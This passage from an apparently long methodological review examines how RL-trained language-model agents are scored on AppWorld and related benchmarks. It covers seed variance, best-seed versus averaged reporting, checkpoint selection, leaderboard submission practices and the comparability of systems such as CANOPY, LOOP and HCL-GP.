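| 8 attempts per task instead of 32 | −16.4 | 3.1 |
| Two updates per batch of attempts | −17.4 | 3.3 |

The last column uses the pooled spread of ProCredit's 4B trainings, since nobody has measured CANOPY's (own calculation). With that spread, the two largest losses are almost certainly real and the other four could be due to random seeds. If CANOPY's trainings vary by only 2 points, the loss from removing the anchor is 2.5 standard deviations, which is fairly convincing, so the conclusion depends mostly on CANOPY's unmeasured spread.

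All six losses are also measured against the same single training of the full method. If that training scored 4 points too high by luck, every component looks 4 points more useful than it is. Six results that all point the same way are therefore much weaker evidence than six separate experiments would be. It would make sense to retrain the full method first. For a fixed total number of trainings, the six comparisons are most precise when the full method is trained about 2.4 times as often as each variant (own calculation).

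Pu and colleagues estimate the noise from reruns at about 0.5 points for each score, but this looks too low. They compute each task's standard deviation over four runs, average these across tasks, and treat the average as if it applied to every task. Most tasks have a standard deviation of zero, because the agent always passes or always fails, while the rest have one of about 0.5. The estimate should average the squared standard deviations instead, which gives about 1 point (own calculation). The loss of 1.8 points with partial credit is then close to rerun noise alone. Pu and colleagues call that result suggestive rather than established.

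The training logs also support the case for the anchor. At step 90, the run without it had a gradient norm (the size of the calculated update) of about 47,000, while every other run stayed below 0.1. This breakdown is more informative than a seven-point difference in scores, although a second seed might have avoided it.

More seeds for the variant with two updates per batch would only confirm that its combined changes hurt performance. Besides updating twice per batch, the variant makes twice as many updates in total, each based on half as many attempts. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that any of these changes could have caused the drop in performance.

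### Faults that every seed shares

A seed changes the random choices within one piece of software, so runs with different seeds share any fault in that software. For example, server faults held Pu and colleagues' early runs near 47%. The rounding problem in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* is a subtler example.

The study trained an 8B model on AppWorld with DAPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can change a token's probability. DAPO stops raising a token's probability once it is 28% above its old value, and stops lowering it once it is 20% below. The higher upper limit gives rare tokens more room to become common, which should keep the output varied, but the variety collapsed on average over three seeds.

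The training software was rounding log probabilities to the less precise BF16 format before DAPO calculated the ratio. This made the ratios slightly too high on average, so rare tokens from successful attempts reached the upper limit too early and tokens from unsuccessful attempts reached the lower limit too late. Both errors make the output less varied. After the researchers removed the rounding and trained in FP16, variety rose quickly instead of collapsing, again on average over three seeds.

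For a token with a probability of 1%, the paper's formula gives an average bias below 0.01% (own calculation), so the theory alone hardly explains such a large effect. The experiment is better evidence. With only the first three seeds, a careful researcher would have concluded that DAPO can't keep an agent's output varied on AppWorld, and would have seen no sign of a problem in the standard deviation.

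The same study repeated Chen and colleagues' comparison of LOOP, which can update several times on one batch of attempts, and RLOO, which updates once and then collects new attempts. It used the same base model and closely matching settings, but with the numerical changes. It also compared the two methods on a newer model of the same size. The table gives average scores on the normal test over three training runs.

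| Base model and numerical setup | LOOP | RLOO | LOOP's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32B, original | 66.4 ± 4.8 | 56.3 ± 3.1 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B, with numerical changes | 75 | 72 | 3 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 66 ± 2 | 77 ± 2 | −11 |

LOOP's lead over RLOO shrinks from 10 points to 3 with the numerical changes, and becomes an 11-point deficit with the newer model. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* gives the numerical changes as the most likely explanation for the higher scores on Qwen2.5. However, the rounding has no measurable effect on RLOO, so RLOO's 16-point rise must come from FP16 or some other difference between the two projects. LOOP's lead over RLOO depends on the base model and the software setup as well as the algorithms. To test whether LOOP is better in general, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with other models and, ideally, with someone else's code.

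### What retraining costs and what it buys

The compute needed to train a model again varies greatly. Chen and colleagues' best LOOP run took 42 hours on 16 GPUs, or 672 GPU-hours, and CANOPY's main run took about 2,690 GPU-hours. In *ProCredit*, the 4B model reached 70.4% on the dev split within six hours on four GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours. Small models let the *ProCredit* team do 63 trainings for its main table alone, while Pu and colleagues did seven for their comparison of variants. Training each of those seven twice more would have taken roughly 35,000 GPU-hours (own calculation, assuming that GPU-hours are proportional to the number of attempts).

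The second and third training runs add the most information. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, ran 20 seeds on each of eight simulated tasks. On average, the confidence interval shrank by more than half between two seeds and three, and by nearly half between three and five. After that, each extra seed narrowed the interval only slightly on most tasks. On two tasks, the scores from three runs happened to be so close that the interval was narrower with three seeds than with twenty.

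Three training runs can also miss a failure. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) trained one algorithm ten times on a control task. Two runs ended at −200, no better than the baseline, while the other eight scored between −154 and −121. Three runs picked at random from those ten would miss both failures 47% of the time (own calculation).

Most budgets can't cover enough trainings to detect small differences between methods. If scores have a standard deviation of 4.8 points across trainings, as LOOP's did, about 15 trainings of each method are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points, and about 90 for a difference of 2 points (own calculation). Detecting differences between finished models costs much less. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites Bjarnason and colleagues' estimate that about nine evaluation runs are enough to detect a 2-point difference between coding agents.

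One training run is sometimes enough. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, says one seed is enough for quantities whose variation researchers can measure within a run, such as how much faster a model generates text. It says one seed is not enough to support a 2-point gain in accuracy or any claim that a method is stable. Researchers don't need three seeds to show that training helped when the gain is 50 points, like CANOPY's over its untrained base model.

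If a group can run only a few extra trainings, the most useful ones are of the main method and its closest rival. The group can then report small effects from single-run variants as unresolved. Reporting scores seed by seed also helps, because the same seed may raise or lower the scores of several methods together. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) trained two robot-control models with the same five seeds. The better model led with every seed, by 0.5 to 1.7 points, although the averages of 79.0 ± 1.2 and 77.9 ± 1.5 look like a tie. Its average lead of 1.1 points is about five standard errors when the scores are compared seed by seed, but only 1.3 when just the two averages are compared (own calculation).

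### What to write next to the ±

A reader first needs to know what the researchers repeated, how many times, and how they chose the checkpoints. *MLToolBench* (2026) explains this well. It trained a 35B agent three times with each of two reward schemes, tested the final checkpoint of each run, and didn't choose any seed or checkpoint by its test score. The table gives each seed's result (69.2%, 68.0% and 68.8% for the better scheme on familiar tasks) next to the mean of 68.7 ± 0.6. It also says that the seeds changed the order of the tasks and the sampling of attempts. All the runs started from the same fine-tuned model, so the ±0.6 doesn't include variation from the fine-tuning.

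The figure after the ± sign also needs a label. The same three LOOP training runs could be reported as 66.4 ± 4.8 (the standard deviation), 66.4 ± 2.8 (the standard error) or 66.4 ± 11.9 (a 95% confidence interval) (own calculation). With so few runs, the formula for the standard deviation matters too. *RLDISCOVER* divides by the number of seeds, while *MLToolBench* divides by one less, which gives a figure 22% larger for three seeds.

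Chen and colleagues do not specify in their appendix whether their ±4.8 is the spread of three averages, one per training, or of all fifteen evaluation scores. If it is the spread of all fifteen, the three averages have a standard deviation of about 5.5 (own calculation). Listing the three averages would remove the ambiguity and take less space than explaining how the spread was calculated.

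## Reporting the best seed

The mean and standard deviation across seeds describe what a training method usually produces, but many papers put the highest test score from any seed in the abstract. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* reports all three for sixteen combinations of model and algorithm, so readers can see how far the best score is from the mean and how the choice between them affects a comparison.

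### Averages and best scores side by side

On AppWorld, the study's protocol has four steps:

1. Train the same model three times with each algorithm, with a different seed each time.
2. In each training run, choose the checkpoint with the highest dev score.
3. Run the three chosen checkpoints on both tests, and report the mean and standard deviation of their scores.
4. For each test separately, add the best score across all seeds.

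The dev split thus chooses the checkpoint within each run, but in step 4 the test itself chooses between runs.

Four of the eight algorithms are new here. GSPO limits how far an update can change the probability of a whole attempt, whereas DAPO limits the change for each token. ADAPO is DAPO with an upper limit that adjusts itself to keep the output varied. The last two are versions of GRPO. One adds a bonus for varied output, and the other, REPO-R, gives rare tokens more weight in successful attempts. These are the scores for Qwen3-32B, with three seeds in every row.

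| Algorithm | Normal, mean | Normal, best | Gap | Challenge, mean | Challenge, best | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 77 ± 2 | 79 | 2 | 61 ± 6 | 71 | 10 |
| GRPO | 67 ± 3 | 71 | 4 | 46 ± 3 | 49 | 3 |
| LOOP | 66 ± 2 | 68 | 2 | 45 ± 3 | 47 | 2 |
| GSPO | 69 ± 1 | 70 | 1 | 51 ± 0 | 51 | 0 |
| DAPO | 73 ± 4 | 77 | 4 | 52 ± 2 | 55 | 3 |
| GRPO with bonus | 71 ± 2 | 74 | 3 | 49 ± 2 | 51 | 2 |
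| ADAPO | 78 ± 2 | 82 | 4 | 58 ± 3 | 62 | 4 |
| REPO-R | 73 ± 4 | 78 | 5 | 54 ± 6 | 63 | 9 |

And these are the scores for the smaller Qwen3-8B, again with three seeds per row.

| Algorithm | Normal, mean | Normal, best | Gap | Challenge, mean | Challenge, best | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 53 ± 5 | 64 | 11 | 32 ± 5 | 40 | 8 |
| GRPO | 46 ± 1 | 46 | 0 | 21 ± 2 | 23 | 2 |
| LOOP | 40 ± 2 | 42 | 2 | 19 ± 2 | 22 | 3 |
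| GSPO | 56 ± 4 | 60 | 4 | 32 ± 3 | 36 | 4 |
| DAPO | 51 ± 3 | 55 | 4 | 28 ± 1 | 29 | 1 |
| GRPO with bonus | 48 ± 3 | 52 | 4 | 26 ± 2 | 28 | 2 |
| ADAPO | 53 ± 2 | 57 | 4 | 30 ± 2 | 33 | 3 |
| REPO-R | 49 ± 1 | 49 | 0 | 25 ± 2 | 27 | 2 |

The gap averages between 3 and 4 points on each test and model size, but individual gaps range from 0 to 11 points because algorithms whose seeds differ more gain more from reporting the best one. These uneven gains can distort comparisons between algorithms. On the normal test with Qwen3-8B, GSPO leads RLOO by 3 points on average but trails it by 4 on best-seed scores. On the challenge test with Qwen3-32B, RLOO leads ADAPO by 3 points on average, which is less than one standard error, and by 9 points on best-seed scores.

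The study's record claim is also weaker when scores are averaged across seeds. The study compares its best-seed scores of 79% on the normal test and 71% on the challenge test with the previous records of 73.2% and 57.6%, both held by the GPT-4.1 system CUGA. RLOO's averages of 77% and 61% are still higher, but the margin on the challenge test falls from 13 points to 3. With three seeds that vary by 6 points, that margin is again within one standard error (own calculation).

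Averaging RLOO's three training runs, instead of using only the best seed, also cuts its lead over CANOPY from 16 points to about 6. With both projects limited to 50 turns and about 32,000 tokens of context, the RLOO runs averaged 61% on the challenge test, and Pu and colleagues averaged 54.6% with CANOPY.

### Whether 79 and 71 belong to one model

The text of *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* attributes both scores to "our best checkpoint", in the singular, but the table takes the best score on each test separately, so the 79 could come from one seed and the 71 from another. If a seed's ranks on the two tests were independent, the same seed would top both a third of the time. The real chance is probably higher, since a training run that goes well tends to raise both scores.

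The headline scores, 79% on the normal test and 71% on the challenge test, are weak evidence that a single model achieved both. ADAPO reached 82% on the normal test, so anyone who just wanted the highest number on each test would have reported 82 and 71. Both headline scores instead come from the RLOO row. But the researchers could also have chosen RLOO first and then taken its best score on each test, which would produce the same pair. Task-by-task results could show whether one model achieved both scores. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld* publishes such results for submissions to its public leaderboard, but none of the high-scoring agents there uses Qwen3-32B. If the scores come from two seeds, no single model scored both 79 and 71, and no agent solved the 73% of all 585 tasks that the two scores together imply.

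The standard deviations raise a further doubt about how the best scores were picked. The best of three scores can be at most 1.41 standard deviations above their mean, or 1.15 if the formula divides by one less than the number of seeds. This limit is reached when the other two scores are equal, because if the best is d above the mean, the others are each d/2 below it and the standard deviation is d/√2. For RLOO on Qwen3-8B, the best normal score is 11 points above the mean with a standard deviation of 5, which no three scores can produce, even with the most favourable rounding. The headline 71 is 10 points above its mean with a standard deviation of 6, which is possible only with very favourable rounding (own calculation).

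A typo could explain the first case, or some best scores may come from a larger pool than the three dev-chosen checkpoints. In the study's table for an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, the best column gives the highest test score "among all seeds and training iterations". If the same rule applied to Qwen3, its best scores came from choosing both the seed and the checkpoint by test score.

That rule matters for another of the study's claims, that its best LOOP checkpoints beat those of Chen and colleagues by about 7 points on the normal test and 9 on the challenge test. Chen and colleagues' figures are averages over five evaluation runs of one checkpoint, while the study's are the highest scores at any point in three training runs. Each training run had thirty test evaluations, making ninety in total. If all ninety checkpoints were equally good and scores varied between reruns as much as Chen and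 colleagues measured, the highest score on the normal test would be about 3.3 points too high (own calculation).

The claim still holds when scores are averaged over three training runs, with LOOP scoring 75% in the new study and 66.4% in the old one. The 75% seems to be the highest point on an averaged test curve, but averaging three runs leaves much less noise, so choosing the peak could raise the score by only about 1.5 points under the same assumptions (own calculation).

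### Three figures called "best"

| Figure | What differs between tries | What picks the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Best seed chosen on the test | The training | The test score that the paper then reports |
| Best seed chosen on dev, then tested | The training | The dev score |
| best@k | The model's sampling, with the same weights | The test's automatic checks, separately for each task |

The first two can differ even when every number comes from the same runs. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *M★*, present a method that designs the memory of a language-model agent. A coding model rewrites the program that stores and retrieves the agent's past experience, 20 times over, and the version with the highest validation score goes to the test. No weights change, so a seed here stands for one complete search rather than one training, but the statistics are the same. On health questions that involve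 interpreting data, five seeds gave these scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Seed | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.424 | 0.390 |
| 1 | 0.381 | 0.382 |
| 2 | 0.378 | 0.357 |
| 3 | 0.397 | 0.411 |
| 4 | 0.380 | 0.413 |

Selecting the seed by validation score gives seed 0, which scores 0.390 on the test, almost the same as the average of 0.391. The best test score is 0.413, from seed 4, but that seed ranks fourth on validation, so nobody would have picked it without seeing the test results. The correlation between validation and test scores is 0.21 (own calculation). Five pairs are too few to establish a correlation, but the figure is close to the 0.10 and 0.18 that Bajgar and colleagues found when only the seed changed.

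Choosing on validation works much better when the candidates really differ. Pan and colleagues also had the coding model write five memory programs in one go, without rewriting, for a benchmark of questions about long conversations. The five averaged 0.227 with a standard deviation of 0.061, and the one that did best on validation scored 0.297 on the test. If the scores followed a normal curve, the highest of the five would average 0.298 (own calculation), so choosing on validation did about as well as choosing on the test would have.

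The third figure, best@k, is the share of tasks that one model solves at least once in k attempts, so it doesn't compare models. Before training, CANOPY's base model had a mean@4 of 32.4% on the normal test and a best@4 of 58.9%. It solved about 54 of the 168 tasks in a typical run, and about 99 of them at least once in four runs. If it had the same 32.4% chance on every task, it would have solved 79% in four attempts (own calculation). The actual figure is lower because the model fails many tasks on every attempt.

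A user can't get that 58.9% without a way to recognise which of the four attempts succeeded. The benchmark's automatic checks do this using knowledge of the correct final state. Attempts at app control, unlike attempts at a maths problem, also have consequences. An agent that tries four times to repay a friend may send the money four times, unless it can rehearse in a copy of the apps.

best@k is more useful for asking whether training taught a model something new or only made it more consistent. Pu and colleagues point out that a single run of their trained model scored 86.9%, which is 28 points above the base model's best@4. They conclude that training added abilities that repeated sampling doesn't reach at this scale. The comparison is a little generous, because 86.9 was a lucky run, but the average of 83.2 still leaves 24 points.

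The same comparison is much closer on software repair, where the trained model averaged 47.9% and the base model's best@4 was 43.8%, so a few more attempts might be enough for the base model to catch up. On AppWorld's normal test, training raised mean@4 by 50.8 points but best@4 by only 34.6, because part of the gain in mean@4 came from succeeding every time at tasks the model could already solve sometimes.

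### How the best score grows with the number of seeds

Pan and colleagues also ran the full method with five seeds on the conversation questions. The scores, which measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one, were 0.459, 0.463, 0.364, 0.394 and 0.423, and their average was 0.421.

A team that ran only two of the five seeds would report a best score of 0.447 on average. The higher score is 0.463 in four of the ten possible pairs, 0.459 in three, 0.423 in two and 0.394 in one. With three seeds, the average best score would be 0.458, because the highest score is 0.463 in six of the ten possible sets, 0.459 in three and 0.423 in one.

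| Seeds | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 |
| 2 | 0.447 |
| 3 | 0.458 |
| 4 | 0.462 |
| 5 | 0.463 |

(Own calculation.)

Adding a second seed raises the expected best score by 0.026 without any change to the method. This calculation understates the gains from later seeds because its result cannot exceed the highest of the five observed scores. If the scores are normally distributed with the same mean and spread, the best of ten would average about 0.486 (own calculation).

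The main results table in *M★* reports 0.459 for this benchmark, which is the score of seed 0. There is no sign that anyone picked this seed for its high score, since seed 1 did slightly better. Seed 0 also supplies the main results on the health questions, where it ranks third of five, and on a set of finance questions, where it ranks first. The single run on conversations was lucky and scored about as high as the best of three runs would be expected to. A reader who sees only one score can't distinguish a lucky first run from a selected one.

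Luck accounts for nearly half of the reported lead on that benchmark. The strongest competing memory system scored 0.373, so seed 0 leads by 0.086, but the average over five seeds leads by only 0.048. A 95% interval for that average (own calculation) runs from 0.368 to 0.473, which just includes the competitor's score. The paper also reports a significance test with p = 0.001, but this test resamples the questions and keeps seed 0's program fixed. It is good evidence that this program beats the competitor but weak evidence that another search would find one that does, and one of the five searches did not. The leads on the other two benchmarks are more reliable, because all ten seeds there beat the strongest competitor.

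### When validation picks one of eight

Choosing the model on validation removes the bias from the reported score, but it can still change which method scores best. Xu and colleagues give an example from the logic puzzles of Enigmata rather than from app control. They compare eight separate training runs with eight learners in Population-Based Post-Training, using both the full method and a version that copies weights but never changes settings. The table gives test accuracy over the last fifth of training, first for all eight learners and then for those with the highest and lowest validation averages.

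| Starting settings | Method | Average of eight | Highest on validation | Lowest on validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Separate trainings | 75.40 | 78.00 | 73.03 |
| Tuned | Population, copying only | 77.73 | 77.76 | 77.54 |
| Tuned | Population, full method | 77.59 | 78.12 | 77.03 |
| Poor | Separate trainings | 40.87 | 45.86 | 26.70 |
| Poor | Population, copying only | 70.07 | 70.47 | 69.68 |
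| Poor | Population, full method | 76.40 | 76.74 | 75.79 |

With tuned settings, the full method leads the separate training runs by 2.2 points on average, but by only 0.1 for the learner chosen on validation. Xu and colleagues explain that with good settings, an occasional separate run already goes well, so the population mainly improves the weaker learners. With poor settings, the full method leads by at least 30 points on every measure because none of the separate runs went well.

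Which of the two tuned comparisons is fairer depends on how a team would use its computing power. Both methods use eight learners. A team that trained eight models separately would score them all on validation and deploy the best one. For that team, the relevant difference is 0.1 points, and a population is hardly worth the added complexity when the settings are already good. The average is a better measure of how dependable each method is and of what a smaller team would get from a single ordinary training run.

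Keeping only the winner can even favour a method that is worse on average. Xu and colleagues also ran eight separate trainings on Nemotron, a mix of maths, science, programming and other tasks, after randomly altering the starting settings of five of them. The average score fell from 49.3% to 45.9%, but the score of the learner that did best on validation rose from 56.8% to 60.0%. The random changes made some trainings much worse and at least one better, and only the better one matters to someone who keeps a single model. A search over settings is supposed to work this way, but it means that reporting only winners rewards variety that reporting averages would penalise.

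The paper has the same measures for AppWorld, where the pattern is less tidy.

| Method | Normal, average | Normal, chosen on dev | Challenge, average | Challenge, chosen on dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate trainings | 77.0 | 78.5 | 56.8 | 68.4 |
| Separate trainings, varied starting settings | 75.6 | 72.8 | 52.7 | 51.1 |
| Population, changing settings only | 77.8 | 81.6 | 56.5 | 54.0 |
| Population, fixed evaluation settings | 82.8 | 84.1 | 60.3 | 62.6 |
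| Population, full method | 84.7 | 86.9 | 63.2 | 64.2 |

On the normal test, the full method beats the separate trainings by about 8 points, both on average and for the learner chosen on dev. On the challenge test, it is 6.4 points ahead on average but 4.1 points behind for the chosen learner. Reporting only the chosen learner would therefore show each method winning one test.

One learner is weak evidence for such a reversal. Across the five groups, choosing a learner by dev score gained an average of 1.2 points on the normal test over choosing one at random. On the challenge test, it gained 11.5 points among the separate trainings and nothing on average in the other four groups (own calculation). The separate trainings included some poor models that could be ruled out by their dev scores. The one with the lowest dev average scored 42.1% on the challenge test. Within the full population,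 the learner with the lowest dev average scored 67.2% on the challenge test, 3 points above the one with the highest. This supports the earlier doubt about whether dev scores can rank good checkpoints for unfamiliar apps.

### The case for reporting the best seed

If two of three training runs go badly, a developer deletes those models and releases the third. Averaging all three lowers a method's score because of models that nobody will run. Researchers also choose the best model when they build on their own work. In an experiment on training in two environments in a row, *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* started the second environment from the best checkpoint of the first.

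A best score also shows what is reachable. One run that solves 70% of the challenge test is enough to show that an open model with 32 billion parameters can do it, no matter how many attempts came before. An average of 61% would not show this.

These are good reasons to publish the best model and its score, but much weaker reasons to compare methods by that score, because it tends to rise with the number of training runs. LOOP's runs had a standard deviation of 4.8 points on the normal test. With that spread, the best of three runs would average 4.1 points above the mean, the best of five 5.6 and the best of eight 6.8 (own calculation). A lab that trains eight times would therefore beat one that trains three times by an average of 2.7 points using the same method. Outsiders also can't easily determine the number of runs, since it should include any that were stopped early or left out of the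 paper.

A larger population can also raise the best score by chance. When Xu and colleagues doubled their Enigmata population from 8 to 16 learners, the highest test score of any learner at any time rose from 79.4% to 81.0%. Doubling the number of evaluations would by itself raise that maximum by up to 0.3 points (own calculation), so chance in the evaluations explains little of the 1.6-point increase. With only one population of each size, luck in training could explain more.

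The argument about deployment also has a gap. The user wants the model that will do best on the user's own requests, but the selected model is the one that did best on 168 particular tasks. Rerunning it on those tasks doesn't show how much of its advantage would carry over to new ones. With LOOP's spread of 4.8 points between trainings and 1.3 between reruns, about 93% of the advantage would remain on a second run. But if scores on one set of tasks predict scores on another as weakly as Bajgar and colleagues found for seeds, with a correlation of 0.18, the 4.1-point advantage of the best of three would shrink to about 0.7 points on new tasks (own calculation). Their networks were older and smaller, and the correlation for app-control agents may well be higher, particularly when some trainings fail outright. Nobody has measured it for AppWorld with enough seeds to tell.

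Choosing the seed on the dev split avoids the bias and requires no extra evaluation, since the protocol already gives every training run a dev score. The developer still releases one model. Its test score will usually be lower than the best seed's, as the health questions show, and the difference is the part of the best score that a user could not have obtained without access to the test.

Reporting the scores of every seed would serve both purposes. For RLOO on Qwen3-32B, that means nine numbers, the dev, normal and challenge scores of each of the three chosen checkpoints. Readers could then calculate the averages, see which checkpoint scored highest on the dev split, and check whether the 79 and the 71 came from the same checkpoint.

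## Leaderboard entries and comparison tables

Public rankings are observational evidence because each team decides what to submit and when, whereas researchers running an experiment decide in advance which methods to run, how often, and with what limits. Leaderboard entries also usually differ in model, turn limit and method at the same time. Readers can still learn from such a ranking, but only if they know how the entries were chosen and submitted.

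### How an AppWorld entry is made

StonyBrookNLP's *AppWorld Leaderboard* (2024) gives the instructions for submitting an agent. The team first runs the agent on both tests on its own computers. It then takes these steps:

1. It packs the outputs into two encrypted files called bundles, one for each test. It labels both with the name of the method and of the language model, a short note on each, and a link.
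2. It uploads the bundles to a public code repository and posts a comment that starts an automatic scoring program.
3. It looks at the resulting entry. If it wants to change the submission, it uploads new bundles and starts the scoring again.
4. When it is happy with the result, it notifies the maintainer, who checks that nothing has changed since the last scoring and adds the entry.

Because the program computes the scores from the agent's actual outputs, a team can't simply claim a number. The encryption helps keep the outputs out of the training data of future language models. The labels have no field for the number of evaluation runs, the number of training seeds, or the rule for choosing the checkpoint. A team can explain these in its paper, but the leaderboard doesn't distinguish an agent that solved 122 of 168 tasks on its only run from one that did so on the best of ten runs.

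The rescoring in step 3 is probably harmless in most cases, since it happens in public and teams need a way to correct a faulty upload. Runs on a team's own computers leave no public record. Teams could already improve on this by entering five runs of the same agent, because the format lets them submit several agents at once.

### Entries next to the averages of the same agents

LOOP and CANOPY each have a leaderboard entry and a published average over several evaluation runs of one checkpoint, with five runs for LOOP and four for CANOPY.

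| Agent | Test | Entry | Average | Difference | Extra tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOOP | Normal | 72.6 | 71.3 | 1.3 | 2 |
| LOOP | Challenge | 47.2 | 45.7 | 1.5 | 6 |
| CANOPY | Normal | 86.9 | 83.2 | 3.7 | 6 |
| CANOPY | Challenge | 67.6 | 66.1 | 1.5 | 6 |

(Differences and rounded task counts are own calculations.)

All four entries are above the averages. This looks like selection, but four ordinary runs would all be above average about one time in sixteen. LOOP's two entries are 1.0 and 1.2 standard deviations above average, based on the spread Chen and colleagues measured between reruns. Its SGC on the normal test is exactly average, at 53.6%.

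CANOPY's 86.9 is the most unusual of the four. The gap between its mean@4 and best@4 implies that single runs on the normal test have a standard deviation of 1.4 to 2.5 points, which puts the entry 1.5 to 2.6 standard deviations above average (own calculation). This is a lucky run but not an extraordinary one. Pu and colleagues label it mean@1, which doesn't show whether it was the first run or the best of ten.

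Two agents are too few to establish that teams pick their best runs. Other explanations are possible, such as a difference in settings between LOOP's entry and the runs in the paper. The most direct evidence would be a dated log of every test run before the submission and the rule for choosing one. Without logs, a larger sample would help. If teams always entered the best of three runs, their entries would be 0.85 standard deviations too high on average. About nine comparisons like the four above would give an 80% chance of detecting this, provided the spread between reruns is known (own calculation). Anyone with a copy of the weights could also rerun the checkpoint ten times and see where the entry's score falls among the results.

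For LOOP, the choice of training run affects the score much more than the choice of evaluation run. Its leaderboard entry exceeds the method's average over three training runs by 6.2 points on the normal test and 5.5 points on the challenge test. Chen and colleagues disclose the choice of training run in their paper, but the leaderboard doesn't show it.

Large leads hold whether agents are compared by their leaderboard entries or by their averages. CANOPY is ahead of LOOP on the normal test by 14.3 points by entries and 11.9 by averages, and on the challenge test by 20.4 points by both. CUGA's entry is ahead of LOOP's on the normal test by only one task, 123 to 122, and a rerun of either agent could easily reverse such a small lead.

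### CANOPY's comparison table

The comparison table in Pu and colleagues' paper covers 19 agents built on 11 different language models. Fourteen of the scores are labelled mean@1, one mean@3, two mean@4 and two mean@8. Some scores come from the leaderboard and others from the papers that introduced the agents.

An ordinary single run and an average over eight runs have the same expected value, though the average is more precise. Mixing averages over different numbers of runs in one table is therefore unfair only if a single run was chosen for its score or happened to be lucky.

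Pu and colleagues most stress CANOPY's lead over ESAT, which is the cleanest comparison in the table because both train the same 14B model. They report a lead of nearly 12 points on the normal test and 9 on the challenge test, but this compares CANOPY's single leaderboard run with ESAT's average over eight runs. If CANOPY's mean@4 is used instead, the leads are 8.0 and 7.6 points. With its lower turn limit, CANOPY leads by 4.3 points on the normal test and trails by 3.9 on the challenge test (own calculation). The table gives no turn limit for ESAT, so it isn't clear which of these comparisons is fair.

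Some of the labels may also be wrong. A single run over the normal test's 56 scenarios can produce an SGC of 75.0% (42 scenarios) or 76.8% (43), but nothing in between. The table lists an SGC of 75.3% for ASSAY, labelled mean@1, and 70.3% for ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. No single run can produce either figure (own calculation). ReAct's scores come from the paper that introduced ASSAY, so ASSAY's developers supplied the baseline for their own method. This is common and often unavoidable, but developers have more reason to tune their own method than its rival.

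The table also leaves out *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared in March 2026, five months before Pu and colleagues last consulted the leaderboard. Its best-of-seed scores are 79% on the normal test and 71% on the challenge test, compared with 75.2% and 58.5% for ESAT, which Pu and colleagues call the next-best trained agent. If the table included these scores, CANOPY would no longer have the highest challenge score among trained agents. CANOPY would still lead if the table used average scores, but with twice as many turns.

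When a method has several published scores, the author of a comparison table has to choose which to use. LOOP's scores on the normal test include 72.6 on the leaderboard, 71.3 averaged over five runs of one checkpoint, 66.4 averaged over three trainings, and 75 as measured by *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* with its numerical changes. A new method that scores 73% is almost seven points above the lowest of these scores and two points below the highest.

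Pu and colleagues warn, in the caption of a chart with the same agents, that the entries differ too much to rank on one axis. The table is more useful for comparing agents that share a model. For example, among the four that train the 32B Qwen2.5 model, LOOP, GVPO and SAGE score within one task of each other on the normal test, and SALT is about six points behind.

*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), a study of phone agents, separates the agents its researchers ran themselves from those with only a leaderboard score. On AndroidWorld, the coding agent Claude Code with Opus 4.7 scores 71.8%, above every agent they reran. UI-Venus has a leaderboard score of 77.6%, but the researchers note that they couldn't verify it because its evaluation code isn't public. This separation makes clear that Claude Code leads only among the agents tested in the same way.

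### How HCL-GP reaches 98%

The highest scores in CANOPY's table, 98.2% on the normal test and 98.3% on the challenge test, belong to a system called HCL-GP. Sohrabi, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Learning and Reusing Policy Decompositions for Hierarchical Generalized Planning with LLM Agents*. Instead of attempting each task separately, it handles a whole scenario at once:

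1. A language model reads the three variants and works out what they have in common and what differs, such as the recipient and amount of a payment.
2. It writes one Python function for the scenario, with the differences as inputs. It can use functions from a library that it built up on earlier scenarios.
3. The system runs the function on all three variants, and AppWorld's automatic checks compare each result with the correct final state.
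4. If any variant fails, the model gets feedback such as error messages and partial results, and revises the function. It has three rounds of debugging.
5. If all three pass, the system splits the function into reusable parts and adds them to the library.

Under the standard procedure, an agent sees one task at a time, never learns whether it passed, and carries nothing over from one test task to the next. HCL-GP's procedure differs on all three points, so Pu and colleagues mark its row as not comparable to the others.

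The retries matter most on the normal test, where the same system with Claude Sonnet 4.6 still scores 96.4% without the library, only 1.8 points less. Few of the functions learned during that test could have helped with other scenarios, since only about three of the 203 that the system used appeared in more than one (own calculation). The library matters much more on the challenge test, where removing it lowers the score by 15.1 points to 83.2%. About 70 of the 638 functions learned during that test appeared in more than one scenario.

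The closest equivalent for an ordinary agent is best@k, which also relies on the test's checks. CANOPY's best@4 score is about 10 points above its average on the normal test and 16 points above it on the challenge test. HCL-GP has a further advantage because it can learn from its failed attempts before trying again.

HCL-GP's SGC doesn't measure consistency across separate attempts, because HCL-GP keeps revising one function until it works for all three variants of a scenario. On the normal test, it solved all three tasks in 55 of the 56 scenarios and none in the last one, so its TGC and SGC are identical. On the challenge test, it completed 136 of 139 scenarios and solved two tasks in the other three (own calculation).

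With the open model GPT-OSS 120B, the system completes none of the normal scenarios without a library and 62.5% with it. Sohrabi and colleagues had Claude write the initial library of 159 functions on the training scenarios and gave it to both models, so some of the open model's improvement may come from reusing a stronger model's code.

HCL-GP's procedure makes sense for a company that repeats the same kind of task many times and can check the results. It is less relevant to someone who asks an assistant to pay a friend, because no program can check the resulting payment history against a known correct one. A test closer to that situation would let the system write its function using feedback on two variants of a task, then run it once on the third variant without feedback.

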